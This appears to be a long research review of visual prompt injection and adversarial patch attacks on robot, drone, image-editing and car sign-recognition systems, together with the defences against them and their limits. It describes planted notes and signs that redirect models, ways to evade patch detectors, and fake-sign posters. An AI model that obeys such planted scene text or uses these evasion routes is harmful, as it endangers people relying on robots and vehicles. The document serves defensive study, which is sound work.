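Notes that changed the sorting rule worked only when the user's command also stated a rule, such as fruit in blue and vegetables in green. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite. Another possible reason is that the other two commands named the blue basket as the item's destination, while the command with the rule left the model to infer the destination.

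In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The researchers conclude that the models read the note and knowingly defer to it. The models clearly read it, but the required answer format put the explanation after the chosen item and basket, so the explanation may only justify a choice already made.

They also attribute Qwen's low rate to its paying less attention to text, not to better judgement, but their own figures cast doubt on this. Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of the failed attacks (about 345 trials) and obeyed it in about 90 trials. So when its explanation mentioned the note, Qwen obeyed about 21% of the time, compared with about 77% for GPT-4o and 58% for Gemini.

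Simple defences worked well in this test. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attack success rate to 6.7% on GPT-4o, 0.3% on Gemini and zero on Qwen. Calling the same model again to check the plan cut it to 4.1%, 2.9% and zero, respectively. Covering all text in the photograph stopped every attack. But sorting fruit by colour requires no reading, so the test couldn't measure how much these defences would impair a robot that has to read medicine labels.

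### Signs a robot should obey

A robot that ignores all writing would miss a road closure sign or a warning about a hot surface. But text in the scene may have more authority than the user's request or none at all, and the camera image doesn't show who wrote it or why. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem trust boundary confusion.

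They demonstrated both errors on a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. When a user asked it to put a toy rabbit in a box, the agent planned to do so despite a handwritten note warning that the paint was still wet. In another scene, irrelevant words in a nearby artwork made it raise a false safety alert and refuse a legitimate request. The agent made the same two errors when given edited street photographs, turning because of an advertisement and driving past a sign saying the road was closed.

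The proposed defence makes three calls to a model. The first transcribes all the text and symbols in the image. The second compares them with the user's request and a set of safety rules, and decides whether they are helpful or misleading. The third writes a plan that follows the sign instead of the request if the verdict is "helpful", or follows the request and ignores the sign if it is "misleading".

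Most of the measurements come from agents that edit pictures, not from robots. The true signs forbade changes to the picture, for example because of copyright. The false signs contained instructions for a different or harmful action. The researchers checked whether the agent's plan was closer to the sign's goal or the user's. In this table, the rate of ignoring true signs is 100% minus the rate of following them.

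| Model | Obeyed false sign, no defence | Ignored true sign, no defence | Obeyed false sign, defence | Ignored true sign, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 35.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 96.3% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 54.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 90.7% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 98.0% | 0.7% | 10.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 95.0% | 2.3% | 9.0% |
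| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0% | 97.0% | 0% | 62.0% |

Undefended GPT-5 and DeepSeek would look perfectly safe if attack success rate were the only measure, but they also ignored nearly every genuine notice. A filter that removed all embedded instructions had the same flaw. With GPT-4o, it blocked every sign, whether true or false.

The defence greatly reduced both errors for most models, but the test was probably too easy. All the true signs were prohibitions and all the false ones were requests for some other action, so a judge could score well by accepting every prohibition and rejecting every request. An attacker could also write a false prohibition. On the sorting task, a false note that the correct basket was out of use succeeded in 89% of trials with GPT-4o and 82% with Gemini.

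The judge also gives one verdict for all the text in a scene, which may cause problems when a true warning appears beside a false instruction. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that three calls in a row may be too slow for driving. They argue that an adaptive attacker would find it harder to deceive both the reader and the judge, but they did not adapt the attacks on readable signs in their tests to the defence.

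Checking who wrote a sign is practical only where the robot knows whom to trust, such as in a household. Burbano and colleagues point out that a vehicle on a public road has to respond to strangers, including road workers holding signs. They argue that the vehicle should judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task. A robot can check some signs against what it sees. In one demonstration, the defence by Chang and colleagues rejected a rooftop sign because the drone could see people on the roof. But a camera usually can't show whether paint is wet. Obeying a false wet-paint warning only delays the task, while ignoring a true one may ruin the toy, so a robot could reasonably accept weaker evidence for a request to stop than for a request to act.

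### How a sign differs from an optimised patch

A sign, like the text of a pop-up, can work on many models, whereas optimised pixels rarely transfer between model families. Chang and colleagues optimised faint noise over whole pictures to control Qwen's editing plans. The noise produced the attacker's plan in up to 94% of cases on Qwen, but in at most 1.3% on GPT-4o. Readable text worked better on GPT-4o, where the most effective wording succeeded in 29% of cases, than on Qwen, where no wording reached 6%.

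Burbano and colleagues also tried an optimised patch on the landing task. It succeeded in only 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the image, and 40% when it covered 64%. They attribute the low success rates partly to the model's step-by-step reasoning. The comparison is weak evidence about patches in general, because it used a different model, LLaVA, and patches of a similar size have worked well against other robot models.

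Models that are better at reading text in images can be more likely to obey false signs. Ling and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed their signs in only 16% to 35% of simulated trials, far less than most of the ten models they tested, and suggest that this was because it was worse at reading text in images. Chang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they used a version of their defence that transcribed the text but didn't judge it, Gemini's rate of obeying false signs rose from 5.5% to 36.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 11.5% to 29.1%. But reading ability alone doesn't determine whether a model obeys a sign, since GPT-5 read the text well and almost never acted on it.

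The models in these studies are older than today's leading models, which read text better and may also have had more training to resist injected instructions. Results for web agents suggest that such training helps. But a web agent can treat most instructions on a page as untrusted, while a vehicle can't treat road signs that way.

A passer-by is more likely to notice and remove a written sign than a pattern of odd colours, because people can read the sign too. The attacker can reduce this risk by showing the text on a screen and clearing it once the vehicle has passed.

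## Masking and filtering defences against patches

A robot or vehicle can't rely on passers-by to remove an optimised patch, so its vision system has to cope with it. One defence is to find the patch and cover it, but the patch detector that Saha and colleagues trained failed once they optimised the patches to fool it. A certified defence, which doesn't need to find the patch, comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the output on a given image, whatever pixels the attacker chooses.

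### Covering every place the patch could be

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a certified defence that works with any image classifier. The defence covers parts of the image with blank square masks and compares the classifier's answers.

The masks have to overlap enough that at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, making each mask p + s − 1 pixels wide guarantees this. For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 picture with six masks in each direction, s is 33 and the masks are 64×64. This gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the picture, to guard against a patch that covers 2%.

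PatchCleanser first runs the classifier once with each of 36 masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If a minority answer stays the same with every second mask, PatchCleanser returns it. If no minority answer passes this check, it returns the majority answer.

Now suppose that a clean picture shows a dog, and that the classifier's answer is "dog" under every possible pair of masks. An attacker adds a patch that makes the classifier answer "cat". PatchCleanser still returns "dog", for these reasons:

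- One mask hides the patch completely and gives "dog", so the 36 answers can't all be "cat".
- If "cat" is a minority answer, one of the second masks will hide the patch and change the answer to "dog". PatchCleanser therefore rejects "cat".
- If "dog" is a minority answer, the mask that hides the patch passes the check, because every second mask also gives "dog".
- If "dog" is the majority answer, every wrong minority answer fails the check, and PatchCleanser returns "dog" by default.

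The argument holds for any pixels in the patch, so it also covers an adaptive attacker who knows the masks and the classifier's weights.

Certifying a picture therefore requires checking the classifier under every pair of masks. There are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks. Pairing a mask with itself is equivalent to using it alone, and these 36 cases bring the total to 666.

Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test pictures that pass this check with the correct label. It is a lower bound on the defended classifier's accuracy against every permitted attack, so researchers don't have to guess the best attack. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer and a patch covering 2% of the picture, Xiang and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 62.1%, up from 26.0% for the best earlier defence. Accuracy on clean pictures was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model.

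Everyday use takes less computation than certification, because a clean picture needs 36 runs of the model if its predictions agree under all the masks. The average time was still 672 milliseconds per picture. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

### What the masks hide

The masks hide useful content along with the patch, and two of them can cover 16% of the picture. PatchCleanser classifies 83.9% of pictures correctly when they are clean, but can certify only 62.1% of all pictures. On an easier set of ten kinds of object, certified accuracy was 96.4%. This suggests that the masks often leave enough visible to tell a dog from a church, but not to choose among 1,000 categories.

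The covering rule also means that any object no larger than the expected patch disappears completely behind at least one mask. PatchCleanser can then certify the picture only if the classifier guesses the object from its surroundings, so the defence may rely on the same visual context that attackers exploit.

Transformers seem to tolerate the masks better than other networks. With the same masks, certified accuracy was 62.1% for the transformer, 53.0% for a ResNet and 53.8% for ResMLP, which also splits images into squares but has no attention. The models differ in size and training, so attention may not explain the gap. All three were trained on images with two large areas blanked out.

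A transformer could in principle skip hidden squares, because attention works with any number of tokens. PatchCleanser instead overwrites pixels, and most of its masks don't line up with the transformer's grid. Even so, the transformer was the best of the three models with this defence. This complicates the earlier comparison of architectures, in which transformers were more vulnerable to small, dense patches.

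### One round of masks instead of two

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) designed *CertMask* to avoid checking pairs of masks. It uses a single round of smaller masks, placed so densely that six different masks hide the patch wherever it is. If the model gives the same answer for every masked image, CertMask returns that answer. If the answers differ and one occurs exactly six times, it returns that one, on the assumption that it came from the six masks that hid the patch. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

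On the same test as PatchCleanser, CertMask had an accuracy of 84.5% on clean pictures and a reported certified accuracy of 75.5%. CertMask applies one mask at a time, and each mask hides less than 5% of the picture, so the classifier receives more of the picture than it does with PatchCleanser.

However, the published theorems prove only that enough masks hide the patch, not that the final vote returns the right label. Suppose six masks hide the patch and give "dog", while a seventh hides most of it and also gives "dog". Then no answer occurs exactly six times, so the vote returns the majority answer, "cat". An attacker could try to design a patch that causes this.

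The 75.5% may therefore measure a weaker property. It is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports. That older defence also checks one mask at a time, but it guarantees only that it will detect an attack. An attacker can make it raise an alarm every time, which is a serious problem for a car with no human driver.

Lyu and colleagues present CertMask as much faster than PatchCleanser because its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, rather than to the square of that number. But CertMask needs many more masks. For the 2% patch, their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, with one run per mask for each image, while PatchCleanser checks at most 666 combinations.

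### What the guarantee assumes

PatchCleanser's proof applies to one square patch no larger than a stated size. If the real patch is larger, there may be no mask that hides all of it, and the guarantee no longer holds. A defender can assume a larger patch, but assuming 64×64 pixels instead of 32×32 lowers certified accuracy from about 62% to 46.1%.

The defender can also allow for other shapes and several patches. In tests on 500 pictures, allowing for any rectangle covering 1% of the picture reduced certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%. Allowing for two square patches of 1% each reduced it to 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for a single patch of 2%. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that list several objects in a picture, which is closer to the task that the corner patch disrupted.

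Certified accuracy is measured on clean test pictures with known labels, whereas a picture from a working camera has no label and may already contain a patch. A defender could replace the true label with the classifier's answer on the unmasked picture and check whether all the masked answers agree with it. But *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that a certified picture can never pass this test once it carries a successful patch. If the patch makes the classifier mistake a dog for a cat, the unmasked answer is "cat", but the mask that hides the patch gives "dog". PatchCleanser would return the right label, but the user would have no certificate for it.

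MRCert certifies some of these pictures by checking combinations of up to four masks. It looks for a first mask under which the classifier's label stays the same whichever three masks are added. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures and compared MRCert with *PatchCURE* (2023), a later version of PatchCleanser that can also mask features inside the network. Of the pictures on which a 32×32 patch fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 24.8%, and PatchCURE none. With 16×16 patches, the figures were 35.1% and zero.

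The extra masks have drawbacks. MRCert certified 39.5% of clean pictures against 32×32 patches, while PatchCURE certified 53.4%. On attacked pictures, MRCert returned the right label 49.0% of the time, compared with 62.2% for PatchCURE, so it is the better choice only when the user needs to know which answers to trust. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.

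### Certifying a movement

A robot's output is a series of numbers, and two safe movements rarely match exactly, so a check for identical outputs would almost always fail. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead requires outputs to agree only within a tolerance. Some of these researchers had also built UPA-RFAS, the patch that transferred between related robot models.

CertVLA computes a movement Aᵢ with mask i over the camera image, then a movement Aᵢⱼ for every second mask j. The difference d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) is the average gap between the two movements, as a share of the largest gap possible. Some pairs of masks change the movement a lot even without an attack, because they hide the cup or the gripper. The researchers therefore recorded the usual difference Qᵢⱼ for each pair in clean runs, at the 95th percentile. The robot may execute Aᵢ as a certified movement if, for every j,

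d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) ≤ τ × Qᵢⱼ

where τ is a tolerance that applies to all pairs. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to Qᵢⱼ.)

At least one second mask hides the patch, and the movement computed with that mask is the same as if the patch had never been there. The executed movement must therefore be close to one the attacker couldn't influence. If Qᵢⱼ is 0.02 and τ is 1.5, for example, the average gap can't exceed 3%. One number can still be much further off than the average. In a single step with seven numbers, one could be off by 21% if the other six matched exactly, which might matter if that number controls the gripper.

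This guarantee covers one decision, which may include several steps of movement. A run counts as certified only if every decision in it passes. If a decision fails, the robot uses the best movement the search found, without a guarantee.

Even a certified run may still fail. The reference movement, which comes from a robot that sees the scene through two masks, may be wrong, and small permitted deviations may add up. Lu and colleagues can prove that the task will succeed only by assuming that every run within the tolerances succeeds, which is close to assuming the result.

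The next table shows results in the LIBERO simulator. A texture attack changes the surface of an object instead of adding a flat patch. "Certified" means the robot completed the task and every decision passed.

| Robot model | Patch, completed | Patch, certified | Texture, completed | Texture, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
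| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

The researchers measured these certified rates under particular attacks, so the rates aren't lower bounds like PatchCleanser's certified accuracy. A different patch could make more decisions fail the check and push the robot into its uncertified fallback. The completion rates are also hard to judge without undefended runs to compare them with. In the earlier tests of UPA-RFAS, π0 completed 86.0% of tasks under a transferred patch with no defence.

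A real robot arm running π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without a patch, 4 with a patch, and 6 with both a patch and CertVLA. Only 3 of those 6 successes were certified. The improvement from 4 to 6 could easily be due to chance.

The strength of the certificate also depends on the tolerance, τ. For the main results, the researchers set τ so that at least half of clean runs should pass. A looser setting would certify more runs but permit larger deviations.

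Delay may be the greatest obstacle. With the 64 masks used in one of the tests, the algorithm needs at least 66 runs of the robot model to certify a decision, and up to 4,161 if the acceptable mask comes last. OpenVLA takes about 0.27 seconds per run on a fast graphics processor, so the runs would take between 17 seconds and 18 minutes if done one after another. Running many at once would reduce the delay, but it would probably still be too long for a robot that has to react to a moving object.

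The size limit is also harder to satisfy on a robot than in a photograph. The patch has to fit under a mask in every camera's view, but it looks larger as the wrist camera approaches it. A patch on the table directly under the target object could therefore exceed the limit just as the robot reaches for the object.

### Looking for the patch without a proof

Defences that try to recognise the patch need much less computation. *STRAP-ViT* relies on the tokens of an adversarial patch having unusual statistics. It turns the numbers in each token into a probability distribution and compares this with the average for the same position in clean pictures. It then alters the most unusual tokens, usually two to eight, with a random combination of three operations, which limit extreme values, shrink the token or smooth out its peaks. The transformer otherwise runs as usual and needs no retraining.

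Against one attack with a 40×40 patch, the defence raised ImageNet accuracy from 3.6% to 78.8%, compared with 80.5% for the undefended model on clean pictures. The paper sets this 78.8% beside PatchCleanser's 62.1%, but the two aren't directly comparable because PatchCleanser's figure is a lower bound on accuracy under any permitted attack.

The results also need checking. One table lists an accuracy of 100.3%, and three pairs of rows for a multi-patch attack have exactly the same numbers as the rows for a different, single-patch attack.

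The researchers tested an adaptive attacker who kept the patch's statistics within the normal range and optimised it to survive the random operations. They report that accuracy fell by at most 15%, but give no detailed results. Other strategies might work better. A 40×40 patch touches between 9 and 16 tokens, so an attacker might make a few of them conspicuous and use the others to carry out the attack. This could succeed if the defence alters only the highest-scoring tokens.

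*RECLAIM* looks for patches in a robot's camera image by finding places that hold the robot model's attention steadily over time. The gripper also holds attention, so RECLAIM uses the joint positions to calculate where the arm should appear and discounts the attention there. This is a sensible way to catch patches that resemble a second arm, as the UADA patches seem to, because the real arm's position doesn't explain attention on a false one.

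Attention sinks and useful objects also attract steady attention, so it doesn't prove an attack. RECLAIM therefore tries nine kinds of edit on each suspicious region, such as greying, blurring or filling it in from its surroundings. It favours edits that draw attention away from the region and raise the model's confidence in its next movement. Different kinds of edit must also leave similar attention on the rest of the scene. When the researchers instead greyed out every suspicious region, the robot completed only 7.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 52.9% for the full method.

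The next table shows the share of runs that OpenVLA completed in simulation. The grey and shuffled squares had the same size and positions as the UADA patch.

| Camera image | No defence | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| Grey square | 67.9% | 59.2% |
| UADA patch with its pixels shuffled | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| UADA patch | 0% | 52.9% |

Without a defence, the harmless squares made almost no difference, so the damage in this test came from the optimised pattern. This result is clearer than those of several earlier patch studies.

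When there was no attack, RECLAIM lowered success on LIBERO's longest tasks from 50% to 30%, although success on the other tasks rose slightly. Its benefit under attack depends on the robot model. On NORA, another VLA, it raised success only from 37.1% to 40.1%.

Steps took 0.55 seconds on average, about twice as long as for the undefended robot. Most steps took no longer than usual, but every twentieth step required a full search of 5.9 seconds. The clutter-removal methods had a similar problem with delays.

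The researchers tested RECLAIM only against patches made in advance, not against an adaptive attacker. An attacker who knew the method could place a patch close to the arm, where RECLAIM discounts attention, or optimise it to change the robot's movement without attracting steady attention. As with the web-agent defences, results against fixed attacks may not predict performance against a determined attacker.

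### Pop-ups, signs and faint changes

PatchCleanser's proof doesn't depend on what the patch contains, so it would cover a small written sign as well as a square of odd colours. But this guarantee would be wrong for a vehicle, because if no content in any region of that size can change the output, a genuine "road closed" sign of the same size can't either.

Computer-use agents have the same problem, because an agent must see a small button to press it, and some mask will always hide that button. Pop-ups are also often larger than the patches in these tests, and the agent outputs a precise command, which is less likely than a label to stay the same under every pair of masks. STRAP-ViT and RECLAIM would probably miss many pop-ups and signs, because ordinary letters and windows needn't have unusual statistics, and an attacker's sign that a robot reads correctly may attract no more attention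 than a useful one.

Masking is harder to use against faint changes that cover a large area. The malicious wallpaper patch filled about a seventh of the screen. With six masks in each direction, each mask would have to hide nearly a quarter of the screen, and two could hide almost half. A product photo is smaller, but hiding it also hides the product the agent is supposed to compare with the others, so the answer may change even if the photo is unaltered. If an attacker changes every pixel slightly, no mask can remove the attack without hiding the whole picture. Blur and JPEG compression act on every pixel, but they come with no guarantee.

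## Laboratory attacks tried on commercial traffic-sign systems

Many cars have a camera system that recognises traffic signs and shows them on the dashboard. Most attacks on these systems alter a sign or put up a fake one, without changing the surroundings of real signs. They are therefore weak evidence about how a model uses context, but they matter because researchers have tried them on commercial products.

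A hiding attack puts stickers on a real sign so that the system misses it. An inventing attack puts up something that the system mistakes for a sign but most people don't, such as a poster that looks like graffiti. Unlike the signs aimed at robots and drones, these attacks don't need a model that obeys written commands.

### Published attacks on cars from the market

UC Irvine (2025) announced the first large-scale test of laboratory attacks on the sign-recognition systems of top-selling car brands. Its researchers tried three representative attack designs from the academic literature, some meant to hide real signs and others to make the systems detect signs that weren't there. Some attacks succeeded every time against a specific function of a specific system, but the overall success rate was 6.67%.

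An average like this can hide very uneven results. It would also be 6.67% if one attack always worked in one of 15 combinations of attack and function, and nothing worked in the other 14. Drivers with the vulnerable system would then be exposed to an attack that always works, even though most drivers would be safe from it.

In its announcement of the study, UC Irvine warned that such attacks could make cars ignore signs, speed or brake suddenly, and it cited Waymo's robotaxis as a reason for concern. The attacks' low overall success rate is less alarming than that warning, and the study tested consumer cars, not robotaxis.

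Part of the low rate is probably due to attacks developed on other models transferring poorly to commercial systems, whose weights car makers keep secret. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured transfer for SIB, an older attack that makes detectors report stop signs that aren't there. In digital tests, SIB succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the detector it was made for, but in only 0.5% to 20.4% on seven others. The Irvine researchers suggest that what the car does after detecting a sign may also contribute to the low rate.

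### Spatial memorisation

Many commercial systems use spatial memorisation, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position. This probably helps when a lorry briefly blocks the view, but it also changes what an attacker has to achieve.

Suppose the camera takes n frames as the car approaches, and the attack works in each frame with probability p. If a single detection is enough for the system to store a sign, a hiding attack has to work in every frame, while an inventing attack has to work only once. If the frames are independent, the chances of success are

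hiding: pⁿ

inventing: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the results for 20 frames.

| Success per frame | Sign hidden for the whole approach | Sign invented at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 88% |
| 50% | almost 0% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 12% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 82% | almost 100% |

An attack's per-frame success rate in the laboratory can be a poor guide to how well it would work on the road. An attack that hides a sign in 90% of frames would fail most times a car approaches the sign, while one that makes a false sign appear in only 10% of frames would usually succeed.

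The Irvine researchers designed measures of attack success that take this memory into account and used them to reassess earlier attacks. Some of their findings contradict claims in the original papers. Ningfei Wang, who led the study, told UC Irvine that memorisation makes hiding a sign harder but makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

Real frames aren't independent, so the formulas exaggerate the contrast. In *AdROD* (2026), a simulated car approached a stop sign that carried adversarial patches. Without a defence, the car did worse as its speed rose, which fits the formula for hiding, because a faster car gets fewer frames of the sign. But the number of frames processed per second mattered much less than speed. Extra frames from almost the same place look almost the same, so they may add few new chances to detect the sign. A faster car also has to detect the sign from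 further away to stop in time.

Distance matters for a similar reason. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test car drove towards a printed stop sign from 50 metres away, and the sign fooled the car's detector at 25 and 20 metres. A car with spatial memorisation would still register the sign if the detector recognised it at any other distance. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work at every distance on the approach, while one that invents a sign may need to work at only one.

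### When one detection is not enough

Ma and colleagues used an image generator to design posters that make cars detect traffic signs that aren't there. They drove two commercial cars past the posters on a sunny afternoon, ten times in each arrangement. A false speed limit or "children crossing" sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of the passes. Between passes, the researchers moved the car away to clear its memory, so that a sign stored on one pass would not count as a success on the next.

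The 97% doesn't mean that cars have become more vulnerable since the Irvine study. Ma and colleagues tested only inventing attacks, on only two cars, and their posters transfer much better than SIB. In digital tests on eight detectors, the posters had an average success rate of 82.7%, compared with 17.0% for SIB. The drives measured what appeared on the car's display, so they don't show whether a car would brake.

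In simulated braking tests with ten runs per poster, the car stopped every time for the researchers' stop-sign poster and never for posters made with earlier methods. They attribute the difference to the distance at which each poster works. In outdoor tests on the detector that SIB, one of the earlier methods, was designed to attack, their poster worked from as far as 30 metres and SIB's only from about 15. At 50 km/h, a car covers 15 metres in about 1.1 seconds, so a fake sign that is detected late may be stored in the car's memory without causing it to stop.

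Some driving systems also seem to stop for a sign only if they detect it for more than a moment. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put a picture of a flower, optimised to look like a stop sign to a detector, on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. One pedestrian biased the car's perception towards stop signs but didn't make the car stop in any of ten runs. Two pedestrians who each wore half of the picture didn't make it stop either while they stood still. When they walked along with the car and stayed in view, it stopped in up to half of the runs.

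The flower's size mattered as well as time. The attack succeeded when Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues enlarged a single pedestrian until the flower was as big as a real stop sign.

A car maker could make it harder to invent fake signs by requiring several detections, but this would make it easier to hide real ones. Suppose a system stores a sign only after detecting it in at least five of 20 frames. Again assuming independent frames, an attack that invents a sign in 10% of frames would succeed on about 4% of approaches instead of 88%. But an attack that hides a sign in 90% of frames would succeed on about 96% of approaches instead of 12%. The best threshold depends on whether a missed sign or a false one is more dangerous, which may differ between stop signs and speed limit signs.

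### What printing, distance and light change

An early test on a real car shows that a physical attack can involve a lot of selection. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues altered speed limit signs so that a system would read a different limit. They had no access to the car's model, so they optimised the signs on their own classifiers and expected few to transfer to the car.

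To avoid printing hundreds of signs, the researchers showed about 1,500 candidates on a television and photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees. About 100 candidates fooled a different classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it could read the original sign. The researchers chose the final set from these by hand, printed the signs at full size and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h.

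About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those did so in almost every lap. The signs had already passed two rounds of selection, so the 40% isn't comparable with the Irvine study's 6.67%. But an attacker could select signs in the same way and would need only one that works.

The results also depend on how success is defined. The car's system sometimes froze for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues counted as a success. They counted it as a failure when the system did not respond to an altered sign, although that is the goal of a hiding attack.

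Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, ran simpler "drive-through" tests without a car. They pinned printed stop signs to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. An attack succeeded if the classifier classified the stop sign as the wrong sign the attacker had chosen. They trained three network designs on American signs (LISA) and German signs (GTSRB).

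| Network and training data | Faint changes | Visible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, LISA | 100% | 100% |
| Large network, LISA | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| Network with spatial transformer, LISA | 0% | 0% |
| Small network, GTSRB | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| Large network, GTSRB | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| Network with spatial transformer, GTSRB | 0% | 100% |

The results depend so heavily on the network and its training data that no single row is a good guide to how a product would behave. The small network trained on American signs, which earlier papers often used for testing, was the easiest to fool.

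Success on a digital image also didn't reliably predict success in print. One network gave the attacker's label with 99.99% confidence when it received the image file, but the same attack never worked in print. Although the attack had few limits on how visible its changes could be, they were almost invisible, so the printer or camera may have lost them. Pavlitska and colleagues don't think this fully explains the gap. Morgulis and colleagues likewise found that an attack needed fairly strong changes to survive resizing and printing.

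Light can affect the success of an attack as much as distance does. Ma and colleagues filmed their posters outdoors from up to 30 metres away and measured the share of frames in which the detector reported the false sign.

| Light | False stop sign | False 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night | 47.8% | 96.6% |

The stop-sign poster lost much of its effect at night, especially at longer distances, while the speed limit poster was hardly affected. Ma and colleagues argue that even a 47.8% success rate per frame amounts to complete success against a car with spatial memorisation. The formula supports this in principle, since ten independent frames would give the attacker an over 99% chance of success. But they inferred this result without driving the commercial cars at night.

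Many physical tests are still very small. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used one speed limit sign with stickers on it, photographed from four distances up to 4.58 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 4.58 metres in a third of a second. The paper's defence raised correct answers from 6 to 12 out of 16, but the 16 answers came from testing four models on the same four scenes.

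### Defences for sign recognition

Patch detectors have trouble with posters that look like ordinary pictures. Ma and colleagues tried the detector NutNet, which reduced their attack's success rate to 44%, but the system then detected only 4% of genuine signs. Another detector, NAPGuard, preserved 97% of genuine detections, but the attack still succeeded in 83% of cases.

They suggest making models give more weight to the text on signs. When they left the text out of their stop-sign designs, the detector still reported a stop sign in 82% of images, but people saw one in only 19%. A detector that required the word "STOP" would force attackers to make posters that people could also recognise as stop signs. But it might miss a real sign whose lettering is dirty or too far away to read.

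Another approach compares the outputs of two models. In the test with the printed stop sign, a second model that outlines objects still found the sign at 25 and 20 metres, and its disagreement with the detector triggered an alarm. But the researchers had optimised that sign only against the detector, so the drive doesn't show how well the comparison would work against a printed sign designed to fool both models.

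### How much robot research uses hardware

Attacks on robots face the same gap between digital and physical tests. Liu and colleagues surveyed security research on robots and other embodied agents and concluded that much of it still relies mainly on simulation. They don't give a total, but their list names a real robot for 16 of the 58 attacks and some kind of physical test for about 25. It names a real robot for eight of the 29 attacks that target cameras or other sensors.

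Even these counts include weak cases. One of the 16 is the study of paper notes beside a robot arm, in which no arm carried out the plans. Another is the patch attack UPA-RFAS, which had only nine real-world runs.

Liu and colleagues recommend three stages of testing: a simulator for large numbers of trials, then real sensors, then a real robot that acts on what it sees. The traffic-sign results support the last stage in particular, because a test with a real camera would have shown how much printing and lighting weaken an attack, but not how the car's memory handles a detection.

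### What carries over to robots and screens

A robot arm also views printed patches through a camera, so attacks on it face the same problems with ink, angle and light as attacks on traffic-sign systems. These problems may be milder indoors, where the lighting is steadier and the patch is often less than a metre away. They do not affect attacks on computer-use agents, because a screenshot contains the attacker's pixels without any loss from printing or lighting. An attack on a screen can still fail for other reasons, such as a change of layout, as the stage-by-stage tests of these agents showed.

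The difference between hiding a real object and making a system see one that isn't there also applies to any system in which one error is enough for an attack to succeed, such as an agent that clicks a malicious pop-up once. Making an agent overlook a warning is harder if the warning stays on the screen, because the attack has to work on every screenshot until the agent acts.

The printed patch that froze a real robot arm worked only while it was in view. A robot that stores the objects it has seen could behave more like the cars and keep reacting to something that was never there. Liu and colleagues warn that long-term memory could turn a brief attack into a lasting one, but only two of the 58 attacks they list target an agent's memory or similar stored context.
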